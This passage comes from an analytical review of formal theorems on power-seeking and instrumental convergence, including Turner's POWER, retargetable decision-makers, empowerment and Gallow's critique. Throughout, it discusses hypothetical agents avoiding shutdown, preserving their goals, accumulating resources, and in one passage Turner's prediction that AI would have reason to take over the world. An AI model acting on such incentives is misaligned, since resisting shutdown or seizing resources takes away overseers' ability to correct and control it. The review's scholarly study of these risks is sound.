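| POWER, γ = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |

At the dead end, the agent gets the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2. At the freest state, the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

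The middle state has reward *x* and its neighbour has reward *y*. If *x* is larger, the agent stays and gets *x* at every step. If *y* is larger, it alternates between the two states, getting *y* on odd steps and *x* on even ones. Either way, it gets the larger reward on odd steps and *x* on even ones. The odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the even steps γ/(1 + γ), so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is near 0, little beyond the next step matters, so the middle state has almost as much POWER as the freest state. As γ approaches 1, its POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.583.

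Each additional option adds less POWER than the one before. If a very patient agent can settle in any of *k* states, its POWER with these rewards is *k*/(*k* + 1), so a second state adds 0.167 and a tenth adds 0.009. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step each way, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, or 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Large differences in a patient agent's POWER therefore come from moves that it can't quickly undo.

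### The distribution can reverse the ranking

These numbers depend on treating all states alike. Suppose the dead end's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and nothing else changes. The dead end then has a POWER of 0.75, more than the freest state. Turner and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the reward is always 1 at the dead end and 0 everywhere else, which gives the dead end the highest possible POWER.

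So a state's POWER depends on the distribution over goals. Independent uniform rewards are a natural way to express ignorance about a system's goal, but someone who knows what the system was built to do is not that ignorant. Turner and colleagues therefore ask which state has more POWER under most of the distributions obtained by shuffling rewards among states.

### A higher average with fewer supporters

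Even with a fixed distribution, the position with the higher average may be worse for most goals, as the sailing boat was for three goals out of four. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where this happens with POWER. An agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern state 2/3. The agent can settle in any of three places from the northern state, but in only two of them from the north-eastern state. With probability 1/3, the best place is the one reachable only by going north, so north is optimal. With probability 2/3, the best place is one of the other two, and going north is a detour. A short detour barely reduces a patient agent's total reward, whereas an agent that misses the best place loses reward at every later step. North is therefore better on average, although north-east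 is optimal twice as often.

This shows that optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition. It also means that agents with random goals will not necessarily go to the states with the most POWER.

### Options an agent can't find

A person filling in a lottery form could pick the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win. POWER still counts her as having it, because it is calculated as if the agent follows the best policy for every goal.

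Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the best policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the others, an astronomical number, to a fifth. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, going right has a POWER of 3/4 and going left 2/3. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth states. For this agent, going right leads to a single outcome worth 1/2 on average, so going left is better.

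Heitzig and Potham also drop the assumption of perfect choice. They want an AI system to preserve the power of the people around it, so they need a measure that fits people. For each possible goal *g*, they use a model of how someone with that goal would actually behave, and calculate C(g), the discounted probability that she reaches it. Her power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

with the sum running over all the goals she might have. Someone who can reach any one of *k* goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ *k* bits of power.

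The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. With ζ = 1, two goals that she can reach for certain add up to the same total as four that she can reach half the time. Heitzig and Potham require that her power increase when some chance of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1, and they suggest 2. The two certain goals are then worth 1 bit and the four uncertain ones 0 bits. This requirement is not obvious, because it adds a preference for reliability to the average. If she is equally likely to have any of the four goals, her overall chance of success is 1/2 whether she can reach two of them for certain or all four half the time.

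### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Another approach leaves out goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a quantity that could guide any animal or robot without a task-specific utility function. They observed that sugar matters to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each brings more options. Players of the board game Othello improved when they learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey with the same main title, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no plans to open a bottle of wine.

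Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a channel that carries information from an agent's actions to its sensors. They define empowerment as the capacity of this channel, which is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a sequence of *n* actions could convey to the sensors *n* steps later. If actions have no perceptible effect, empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues show that when every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight distinguishable states has 3 bits of empowerment.

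If the agent can tell all states apart, its empowerment in Turner's example is 0 bits at the dead end and 1 bit at both the middle state and the freest state, for every *n*. From either of the latter two, the agent can arrange to be in either of two places at any given moment. POWER differs between them because the agent can stay in whichever place it prefers only if it starts from the freest state.

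Turner and colleagues give two more cases in which empowerment and POWER differ. In the first, empowerment depends on whether the horizon *n* is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as *n* grows, whereas POWER does. For the second, suppose someone has two possible lunches and two possible suppers. Whether her lunch determines her supper or she chooses each meal separately, she can reach two outcomes at each meal, so her empowerment at each horizon is the same. But choosing separately gives her four possible days instead of two. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states could fix this.

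Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a measure of that kind and find a more serious difference. A person has one of four goals, and a robot can set up her surroundings in two ways. In the first, she cannot reach any of her goals, but she has a board of seven switches and can flip one or none at each of three steps. These eight choices per step give 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches are frozen, but she can reach whichever goal she has at the first, second or third step, or not at all. With four possible goals, that gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first setup, in which she cannot reach her goal.

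Klyubin and colleagues recognized that influence need not be useful. An animal that can produce a flash of light in the dark, and see it, gains empowerment whether or not the flash helps it. They wanted a measure that doesn't require anyone to say which states matter, so it also counts influence that has no use.

The disagreement is milder in random environments than in ones designed to produce it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. Empowerment and the average chance of achieving a goal ranked roughly four out of five pairs of states in the same order. This setting favours agreement because everything the agent can influence matters to at least one goal.

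Averaging over goals avoids the mistake about the switches only if the distribution of goals reflects the fact that the person cares about the four outcomes and not about the switches. Suppose instead that every arrangement of the switches had its own independent random reward, as in the three-state example, and that the interaction went on indefinitely. A very patient agent could find the best of the seven switches' 128 arrangements and leave it there, for a POWER of 128/129, or about 0.99. In the other set-up, the agent could settle only at the start or at one of the four goals, for a POWER of 5/6, or about 0.83, so POWER would favour the switches too.

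## What do the theorems about most reward functions prove?

Because a state's POWER depends on the distribution over goals, Turner and colleagues look for comparisons that don't require choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the same states. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many of these reward functions favour the option that leaves more possibilities open as favour the alternative.

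### Reshuffling a goal

A permutation rearranges the states, and applying it to a reward function changes which state gets which reward. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can turn it into.

Suppose a robot in a corridor must either switch itself off for good or go to the kitchen, the library or the workshop and stay there. Its goal gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for being in any of the rooms. Moving the 1 from one destination to another produces four goals, and only one of them favours switching off. With *k* rooms there are *k* + 1 such goals, and still only one favours switching off. With 99 rooms, that is one in a hundred. (The corridor is a state too, so the orbit also contains a goal that rewards being there. As the robot has to leave at once, that goal gives it no reason to prefer one destination to another.)

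The share is still a quarter when the goal ranks all four destinations. There are 24 ways to assign them rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and switching off gets the 3 in six of those.

Orbits also make it possible to compare how many goals favour each option. A simple count over the whole space doesn't work because, as Gallow shows, infinitely many desires favour each of two acts. But each orbit is finite, since *n* states allow at most *n*! permutations, and every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. Turner and colleagues can therefore count within each orbit. They say option B is at least as good as option A for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour B as strictly favour A.

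"Most" can mean less here than in ordinary speech. The definition is satisfied even when equal numbers of goals in an orbit favour each option, so Turner and colleagues prove separately, for suitable cases, that strictly more goals favour B in at least one orbit. Many goals in an orbit may also favour neither option. Suppose the robot can go to any of 99 rooms or switch off, and its goal gives a reward of 1 to 50 of these 100 destinations and 0 to the rest. Half of the reshuffled goals reward being off, so switching off is as good as anything else the robot could do. Under the other half, going to a rewarded room is strictly better. No goal in the orbit strictly favours switching off, so staying on counts as favoured by most of them, although half give the robot no reason to stay on.

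To compare the POWER of two states, Turner and colleagues reshuffle whole distributions of goals. The reshuffled versions of a distribution make up its orbit. Suppose a theorem shows that, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give state A more POWER than state B as give it less. A distribution that treats all states alike, such as one with independent uniform rewards, doesn't change when reshuffled, so it is the only member of its orbit, and A must have at least as much POWER as B under it. The theorem is less informative about a lopsided distribution. If someone has evidence that the robot wants to switch itself off, the orbit of her distribution includes others that lean just as heavily towards the kitchen or the library. Her distribution may well be in the minority, but that gives her no reason to change her mind.

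### Copies of an option set

Turner and colleagues require only that the larger option set contain a copy of the smaller one, whereas Tarsney's inclusion relation requires it to contain the smaller set itself. The larger set contains a copy if we can pair up some of the states and swap the two states in each pair so that everything in the smaller set becomes something in the larger one.

In the earlier three-state example, the futures available from the middle state and from the freest state take place in different states, so neither set contains the other. But if we swap the middle state with the freest state, and their two neighbours with each other, the middle state's two futures, staying and alternating, become two of the freest state's three futures.

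The copy only has to include futures that are the single best choice under some reward function. Turner and colleagues call the other futures dominated and leave them out. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two places, alternating between them is dominated because it is never strictly better than staying in the better one.

### Why the larger set can't lose the vote

The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, so the proof can pair each goal that favours the smaller set with a reshuffled goal that favours the larger one. Suppose that, for some reward function, the best future in the smaller set is worth 7 and the best in the larger set is worth 4. If we swap the rewards between each state in the smaller set and its counterpart in the copy, the copy's best future is worth 7, so the larger set now offers at least 7. The smaller set now offers what the copy did before, which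 was at most 4 because the copy is part of the larger set.

Swapping the same pairs again restores the original goal, so the swap can't turn two different goals into the same one. Each goal that favours the smaller set therefore has its own partner, in the same orbit, that favours the larger set. The argument for POWER is the same, with 7 and 4 as averages over a distribution of goals.

Some goals favour the larger set both before and after the swap, and these can give it a clear majority. Suppose the middle and freest states have no reward, the middle state's neighbour has a reward of 0.8, and the freest state's neighbour has a reward of 1. A very patient agent averages 1 per step from the freest state, by staying at its neighbour, and 0.4 from the middle state, by alternating between that state and its neighbour. After the swap, the agent averages 0.8 from the freest state and 0.5 from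 the middle state, so the freest state is better either way.

### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 applies this argument to states. If the futures available from one state contain a copy of the undominated futures available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions with bounded rewards. This holds at every discount rate.

In pairwise comparisons, most distributions therefore rank the freest state above the middle state, and each of those above the dead end. Turner and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean most distributions rank all three in that order. If three out of five distributions rank the middle state above the dead end, and three out of five rank the freest state above the middle state, there may be only one that does both.

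Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, and the futures that begin with the right-hand door contain a copy of those that begin with the left-hand door. If the agent can't return to the choice after going left, going right leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. Going right is also at least as good as going left for most reward functions, as long as the agent can reach the places behind each door only by going through that door. Without this last condition, the agent might get to the best room on the right through a window and not need the door.

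These results also hold at every discount rate, but the symmetry they need is hard to find. A visit distribution gives more weight to earlier visits, so a future and its copy must match step by step. If the rooms on the right are one step further away than those on the left, an agent that cares mainly about the near future may do better on the left, however many rooms there are on the right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that environments rarely meet the condition exactly. As an example, they suggest that optimal agents moving through a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because that only removes options.

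### Where a very patient agent ends up

Timing matters less to a more patient agent. Theorem 6.13 covers the limiting case, in which γ equals 1 and the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. That average is affected by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, but not by how long it takes to get there. Staying in the kitchen for ever gives the kitchen a fraction of 1, and alternating between the kitchen and the library gives each 1/2. Turner and colleagues call such a list of fractions a recurrent state distribution.

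The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns that the agent can reach from the same starting point. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any states with the remaining undominated patterns. Then, for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as good as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues expect many environments to meet this condition because many environments contain repeated parts. For example, if one door leads to a single room and another leads to two rooms just like it, the patterns available in the single room have a copy in each of the other two.

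Corollary 6.14 needs much less symmetry. If the agent can reach a state where it could stay for ever, and can also reach another such state, then for most reward functions it does at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the first. If it can reach at least two others, it is false that for most reward functions it does at least as well by ending up in the first. This generalizes the robot's choice among rooms. The environment needs no repeated structure, because one place to stay for ever is always a copy of another.

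Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that is to end up anywhere else must avoid it altogether. For other states, the corollary implies only that the agent will tend not to stay there for ever. A robot might still stop in the middle of a room on its way somewhere. The conclusion about shutdown also depends on representing shutdown as one state, and Thorstad argues that a designer could easily change this.

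Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of the game but replace the usual score with arbitrary rewards for its states. A ghost is just to the left of the player. Going left leads at once to a "game over" state that shows the final position, while the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run patterns, so under most reward functions it is best not to go left. Some of those other patterns are also "game over" states, reached later and with the pieces in different positions. Most goals therefore give the player a reason not to die now, but many of them may be best served by dying later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also stresses that the theorems cover most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all of them. If a goal rewards the immediate ending above all others, going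 left is still best.

### What the 2021 theorems leave open

The theorems are about optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partially observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but don't prove it.

Small differences in probability can also break the symmetry. Suppose a robot slips 10% of the time when crossing one room and 11% of the time when crossing another. The rooms are nearly the same, but no swap of states turns one room's probabilities into the other's. Turner and colleagues leave such near matches to future work.

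Theorem 6.13 is about where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. As Turner and colleagues' northern detour example showed, the state with more POWER may be out of the way for most goals. The theorem has clear implications for the next action only at a fork where the branches lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. A branch whose set contains a copy of the other's tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

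The results for γ = 1 also extend only partly to very patient agents with γ below 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the same extension of their claims about optimal behaviour to later work.

Counting every member of an orbit equally is another simplification. Turner and colleagues point out that people are more likely to write down some reward functions than others, and that designers usually try to choose good ones. But they say it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but a result about most members of the orbit can't show it.

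The largest gap is between avoiding shutdown and taking resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER takes power from others. Thorstad notes that they offer little argument for the conjecture, although the worry about AI depends on it. In the dissertation that includes these theorems, Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. That prediction is about what such an AI could do and would gain, and the theorems don't establish either.

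### Agents that don't optimise

The proof uses optimality only to ensure that changing the goal changes the choice in a corresponding way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this correspondence is enough, even without optimality.

Here, a procedure is anything that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of each outcome. It is "simply retargetable" from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Then, in every orbit (the set of all permuted versions of a parameter), at least as many parameters favour B as favour A.

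Turner and Tadepalli reduce Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying at once, eating a cherry or eating an apple. They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, and calculate what four kinds of agent would do. A maximiser picks the best outcome and a minimiser picks the worst. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it can pick any outcome but strongly favours better ones. The table gives each agent's chance of survival.

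| Utility of cherry, apple, death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |

The maximiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent favour survival for four of the six utility functions. The minimiser does too, because the worst of the three outcomes is usually one of the two that involve staying alive. The satisficer favours survival for only two and is evenly split for the other four, but it still meets the definition because it never favours death.

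### How large is the majority?

Turner and colleagues left open whether more ways of swapping states would guarantee a larger majority. They conjectured that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour going right. Turner and Tadepalli prove this when the larger set of options contains that many copies of the smaller one.

The general theorem is about procedures that are retargetable in *n* ways. Each orbit must have *n* permutations that each turn every parameter favouring A into one favouring B. The new parameters must be among those under consideration, and different permutations must never produce the same one. Parameters that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to 1 in every orbit, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the parameters make B at least as likely as A. For the robot that can switch off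 or settle in any of *k* rooms, we can swap being off with being in any one of the rooms, so *n* = *k*, which agrees with the count by hand.

Without the condition that the permutations produce different parameters, the same parameter could be counted twice. Turner and Tadepalli construct an orbit of six parameters, three favouring death and three favouring survival. Either of two swaps turns any parameter that favours death into one that favours survival. Applying both swaps to all three produces only three different parameters, so the orbit is evenly split and survival does not have a two-to-one majority.

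This result most directly supports the idea that incentives get stronger as options increase. But *n* depends on how many distinct outcomes the model contains, which is up to the person who builds it. If we divide the kitchen into ten places where the robot could stand, *n* goes up by nine, even though the robot can't do anything it couldn't do before.

### Which decision rules qualify?

Any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options qualifies, as long as the larger set contains copies of the smaller one and the swaps leave the whole set of available options unchanged. Besides the four in the table, Turner and Tadepalli include an agent that looks at a few randomly chosen options and takes the best. If it draws twice at random from the three Pac-Man outcomes, with repeats allowed, it survives with probability 4/9 even when death has the highest utility. They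 also include quantilizers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options, but for these they assume that the agent would otherwise be equally likely to pick any option.

A simple learner can qualify too. Turner and Tadepalli describe one that chooses among five actions over 100 trials, usually taking the action that has done best so far but sometimes exploring at random. It then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. If it explores one time in five, it has at most a 0.6% chance of never trying the best action, so it nearly always chooses as a maximiser would.

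Some qualifying rules don't involve wanting anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends the player to the ghost only if the number is 1. Another ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so the player survives two times out of three. The phrase "tend to seek power" in their title is therefore misleading as a description of motives. They prove that these rules usually lead to outcomes in the larger set. Following even the random rule takes some competence, because the player has to bring about the final outcome it picks. A player who pressed buttons at random might soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

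A rule that always chooses death, whatever its parameter, does not qualify. A single parameter can also disqualify a rule. If all rewards are zero, permuting them changes nothing, so a learning system that stays where it is when it gets no reward will stay there under every permutation. Turner and Tadepalli have to exclude this case.

### Retargeting a training process

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training, where the parameter is the reward function the designers supply and the result is a trained agent. They use the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure, and ask whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps.

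For most reward functions over the final screen, an agent that maximised reward perfectly would leave the first room. The screens it can see only by leaving vastly outnumber the others, and *n* is their ratio, rounded down. However, most of these reward functions would look like random noise to a person. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider rewards that depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is carrying at the end. The first room contains only a key. Swapping the weight on keys with the weight on each of the other three items shows that a perfect maximiser would leave under these rewards by a majority of three to one.

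Real training may not be retargetable in this way. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored zero on the game, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never got even the first key. Changing the weights on swords and torches makes no difference to an algorithm that never finds any. An algorithm that could explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword, would respond to the weights. If it stayed in the first room because keys were worth more than swords, swapping the two weights would make it leave.

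From such cases, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to teach many different tasks. Sufficiently advanced training would then tend to produce agents that seek power. The comparison with DQN supports the first step, since an algorithm can't pursue outcomes it never discovers. It gives less support to the second, because designers who can direct a system towards many outcomes may not be equally likely to choose each one. They accept that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI, and that the results wouldn't be concerning if the system shared human interests. They also don't see how to apply the results to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

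The conclusion can also depend on whether the agent is rewarded for its actions or for the final outcome. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every move except going down the ladder is fatal. If the agent is rewarded for the first move itself, reshuffling the rewards among the moves makes a fatal move best four times out of five, so most such agents die. If it is rewarded for where it ends up, most agents go down and live, because going down leads to far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes.

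## What changes if goals can concern anything, including the act itself?

Whether agents with unknown goals tend to act alike depends on what their goals can be about. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, most goals about where the player ends up favour going down the ladder, but most goals about the first move itself favour a move that kills the player. Gallow lets goals be about anything, and finds less convergence than Bostrom expects.

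### Outcomes that record the act

Gallow distinguishes two ways of describing a decision, adapting terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small-world decision, the same outcome can follow from different acts. In a grand-world decision, each outcome includes enough detail to show which act the agent chose, so different acts can never lead to the same outcome.

The student choosing a hall of residence faced a small-world decision, because she could end up in North with either the two-hall form or the three-hall form. That is why the three-hall form was never worse. If she may also care which form she fills in, "North after the two-hall form" and "North after the three-hall form" are separate outcomes, and someone who hates paperwork might prefer the first. The two forms then no longer share any lottery, so Tarsney's inclusion and interiority relations can't rank them. If her utilities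 for the six new outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the chance that she takes the three-hall form falls from two in three to about 53%.

Gallow prefers grand worlds because real agents live in one. Suppose an AI that wants to calculate digits of π can either carry on or take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else. We can't use a model to judge how likely the AI is to take the break if the model ignores the possibility that the AI would rather keep calculating. This is a good reason to count an act's drawbacks among its outcomes. It is a weaker reason to suppose that agents care about acts for their own sake, because if the AI dislikes breaks only because they delay the digits, its goal is still about digits.

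Gallow's Proposition 1, that infinitely many desires favour each of two acts with different expected consequences, holds in both small and grand worlds. But even if, for each rival, some desire favours an act over it, there may be no desire that favours the act over all its rivals at once. Suppose that for each outcome an agent has one act that is certain to bring it about, plus a further act that might bring about any of them. In a small world, no goal makes the uncertain act better than all the others, because the agent can get its favourite outcome for certain. In a grand world, an agent that likes surprises might prefer the uncertain act. Proposition 2 generalises this by stating that, in any grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make any given act the best one. Gallow proves this by assigning a high utility to every outcome in which the agent performs that act and a lower utility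 to all the rest.

### Why any two acts are evenly matched

To find out how likely an act is, Gallow treats the agent's desires as a random draw that meets three main conditions. First, every outcome has the same expected utility. Second, each outcome's utility is as likely to be above this average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, the utilities are independent, so knowing how much the agent likes some outcomes doesn't help predict how much it likes the others. Tarsney's conditions don't require this symmetry or independence.

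Proposition 3 is that desires drawn in this way are as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. This is true in small worlds too, because any desires that favour A have an equally likely mirror image that favours B. The mirror image reflects every utility about the average, so an outcome 3 units above it moves to 3 units below.

The result can fail without the symmetry. Suppose each outcome independently has a 10% chance of being worth 1 to the agent and is otherwise worth 0. Act A leads to one outcome for certain, and act B is equally likely to lead to either of two others. A is better 9.9% of the time, B is better 17.1% of the time, and otherwise they tie. B is better more often because only one of its two outcomes needs to be worth 1.

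### Three or more acts

Even when each act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, three acts may not be equally likely to be the best. Suppose two acts each lead to one certain outcome, and a third is equally likely to lead to any of four other outcomes. If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the third act's expected utility is the average of four draws, so it tends to be closer to the mean than the utilities of the other two. The third act is better than each of the others half the time, but it is the best of the three only 28% of the time, compared with 36% for each of the others. It is also the worst only 28% of the time.

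Gallow's Proposition 4 covers all grand-world decisions with normally distributed utilities. Gallow measures how concentrated an act's consequences are by ‖P‖ = √(Σ p²), summing over the probabilities p of the act's outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. An act with a higher ‖P‖ is more likely to be best. Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less up to chance.

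However, by Proposition 5, in a grand-world decision among *n* acts, the agent chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. To be the best, an act must beat all *n* − 1 rivals. It has an even chance against each of them, and beating one doesn't make it less likely to beat the next. In the example, the uncertain act's chance of being chosen would approach 25% if its probability were spread over more outcomes. With ten acts the minimum is only 0.2%, so this result matters mainly for decisions among a few acts.

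### Take or Wait

Propositions 3 to 5 apply to acts with fixed probabilities of each outcome. A first step in a longer series of choices is different because its outcome also depends on what the agent wants later.

Gallow's example is a game called Take or Wait. Each day, the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes, the agent must take the fifth if it reaches the last day, and its utilities for the five results are drawn independently from one distribution. It has five plans, one for each prize, and it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But it takes the first prize only if it likes that prize best, which has a probability of 1/5. The other four plans begin with waiting, so the probability that it waits on the first day is 4/5.

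Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan and sticks to it, while a "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose later and picks its first step accordingly. Both wait in this game, the resolute agent because four of the five plans start with waiting, and the sophisticated agent because it compares the first prize with the best of the rest.

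This removes the apparent conflict with Turner and colleagues. Their theorems compare everything an agent can do after one first step with everything it can do after another, whereas Proposition 3 compares two complete plans. The futures that begin with waiting contain four copies of the one that begins with taking the first prize. Within an orbit of reshuffled goals, those that favor waiting therefore outnumber those that favor taking the first prize by at least four to one. This still holds in grand worlds, because the theorems require only that the larger option set contain a copy of the smaller one, not the same outcomes.

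Reflecting the agent's desires, as in the argument for Proposition 3, doesn't restore the balance between first steps. If an agent waits for the third prize, reflection makes that prize its least favourite. Its new favourite is probably another of the later prizes, in which case it still waits.

### Keeping one's desires

Gallow also finds some support for Bostrom's claim that agents will tend to preserve their goals. Suppose an agent will choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose *a*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, it has a 50% chance of preferring *b*, in which case it keeps its desires. If it prefers *a*, it is indifferent between changing its desires and keeping them. If it settles ties by tossing a coin, it has a 75% chance overall of keeping its desires.

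In the grand-world version, the agent may also care whether its desires change. It then compares *a* with changed desires to the better of *a* and *b* with its present desires. If the three utilities are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the best outcome is one where the agent keeps its present desires is 2/3. The tendency to keep its desires therefore survives but is weaker. It has the same source as the tendency to wait, because by the agent's present standards, keeping its desires gives it two options and changing them gives it one.

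In other decisions, an agent has reason to let its desires change. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one again. If the agent protected its desire to press the left button, it would never press that button, because doing so would change the desire.

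### More choices without more safety

An option can give an agent more choices later while making it less likely to survive. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires will probably play.

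We can check this for a game that allows at most three pulls of the trigger. If the agent's utilities for the seven possible results are independent draws from the same normal distribution, it chooses roulette about 70% of the time. Three of its four plans begin with roulette, but the figure is below 75% because those plans leave more to chance. The example depends on the safe option leaving the agent with no further choices. Real agents more often face the reverse, where staying safe leaves many choices open and being destroyed ends them.

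In that situation, Proposition 3 itself gives some reason to expect an agent to choose survival. Suppose destruction leaves the agent with one fixed lottery. Destruction is its best choice only if that lottery beats every plan that involves surviving. The lottery beats any one of those plans only half the time, so it can't beat them all more than half the time. Suppose there are two such plans, each equally likely to lead to any of 16 outcomes of its own, while destruction has one certain outcome. The agent then chooses destruction about 45% of the time. If each of the two plans also led to a certain outcome, it would choose destruction 33% of the time.

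Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. An agent that improves its own mind may not be able to foresee what it will then choose, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Keeping a new and disruptive agent running could also make the future harder to predict than shutting it down. Gallow is also cautious about the claim that such an agent would want to get rid of people. Whether that plan succeeded would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict, and a world without other decision-makers might leave the agent fewer choices.

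Even where there is a bias, it may be small in absolute terms. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. This caution is fair when there are many options, but it applies less to a choice between two first steps, such as taking the first of five prizes or waiting, where a large majority of goals can favor the same step.

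### Resources and the independence of desires

The argument about complete plans and first steps also came up when Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online. One reader objected that the paper's propositions don't model an agent putting itself in a better position for later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent changes slightly at each of a million steps. The agent can also spend a step improving its technology so that its later changes are larger. The reader expected nearly all random goals to favour improving the technology early, even though any two complete plans are evenly matched.

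Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other here. More plans may begin with the improvement, but those plans may be less predictable. Gallow had "no idea which of these biases will win out", and either can. If two plans begin without the improvement and lead to certain outcomes, while three begin with it and spread their probability very thinly over many outcomes, the agent skips the improvement almost three times out of four. With enough extra plans that begin with the improvement, the agent would usually choose it instead.

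The reader then suggested removing both biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same after the improvement. But if each complete history has its own independent utility from the same distribution, the improvement now has no advantage, because it leads to different histories but not to more of them. The reader needs similar histories to have similar value, which Gallow's independence condition rules out. Other readers criticised the condition for this reason.

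How often a resource is useful depends on which goals are possible and how likely each one is. Suppose a machine can raise or lower the temperature of a room by one degree, or first fetch better equipment and then raise or lower it by ten. Either way, it can reach two final temperatures. If its utilities for the four results are independent draws from one distribution, fetching the equipment is best half the time. Now suppose the machine wants the room as close as possible to a target temperature, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 degrees below the present temperature to 20 degrees above. The equipment helps whenever the target is more than 5.5 degrees from the present temperature, which is 72.5% of the time. If the target is always within five degrees, the equipment never helps.

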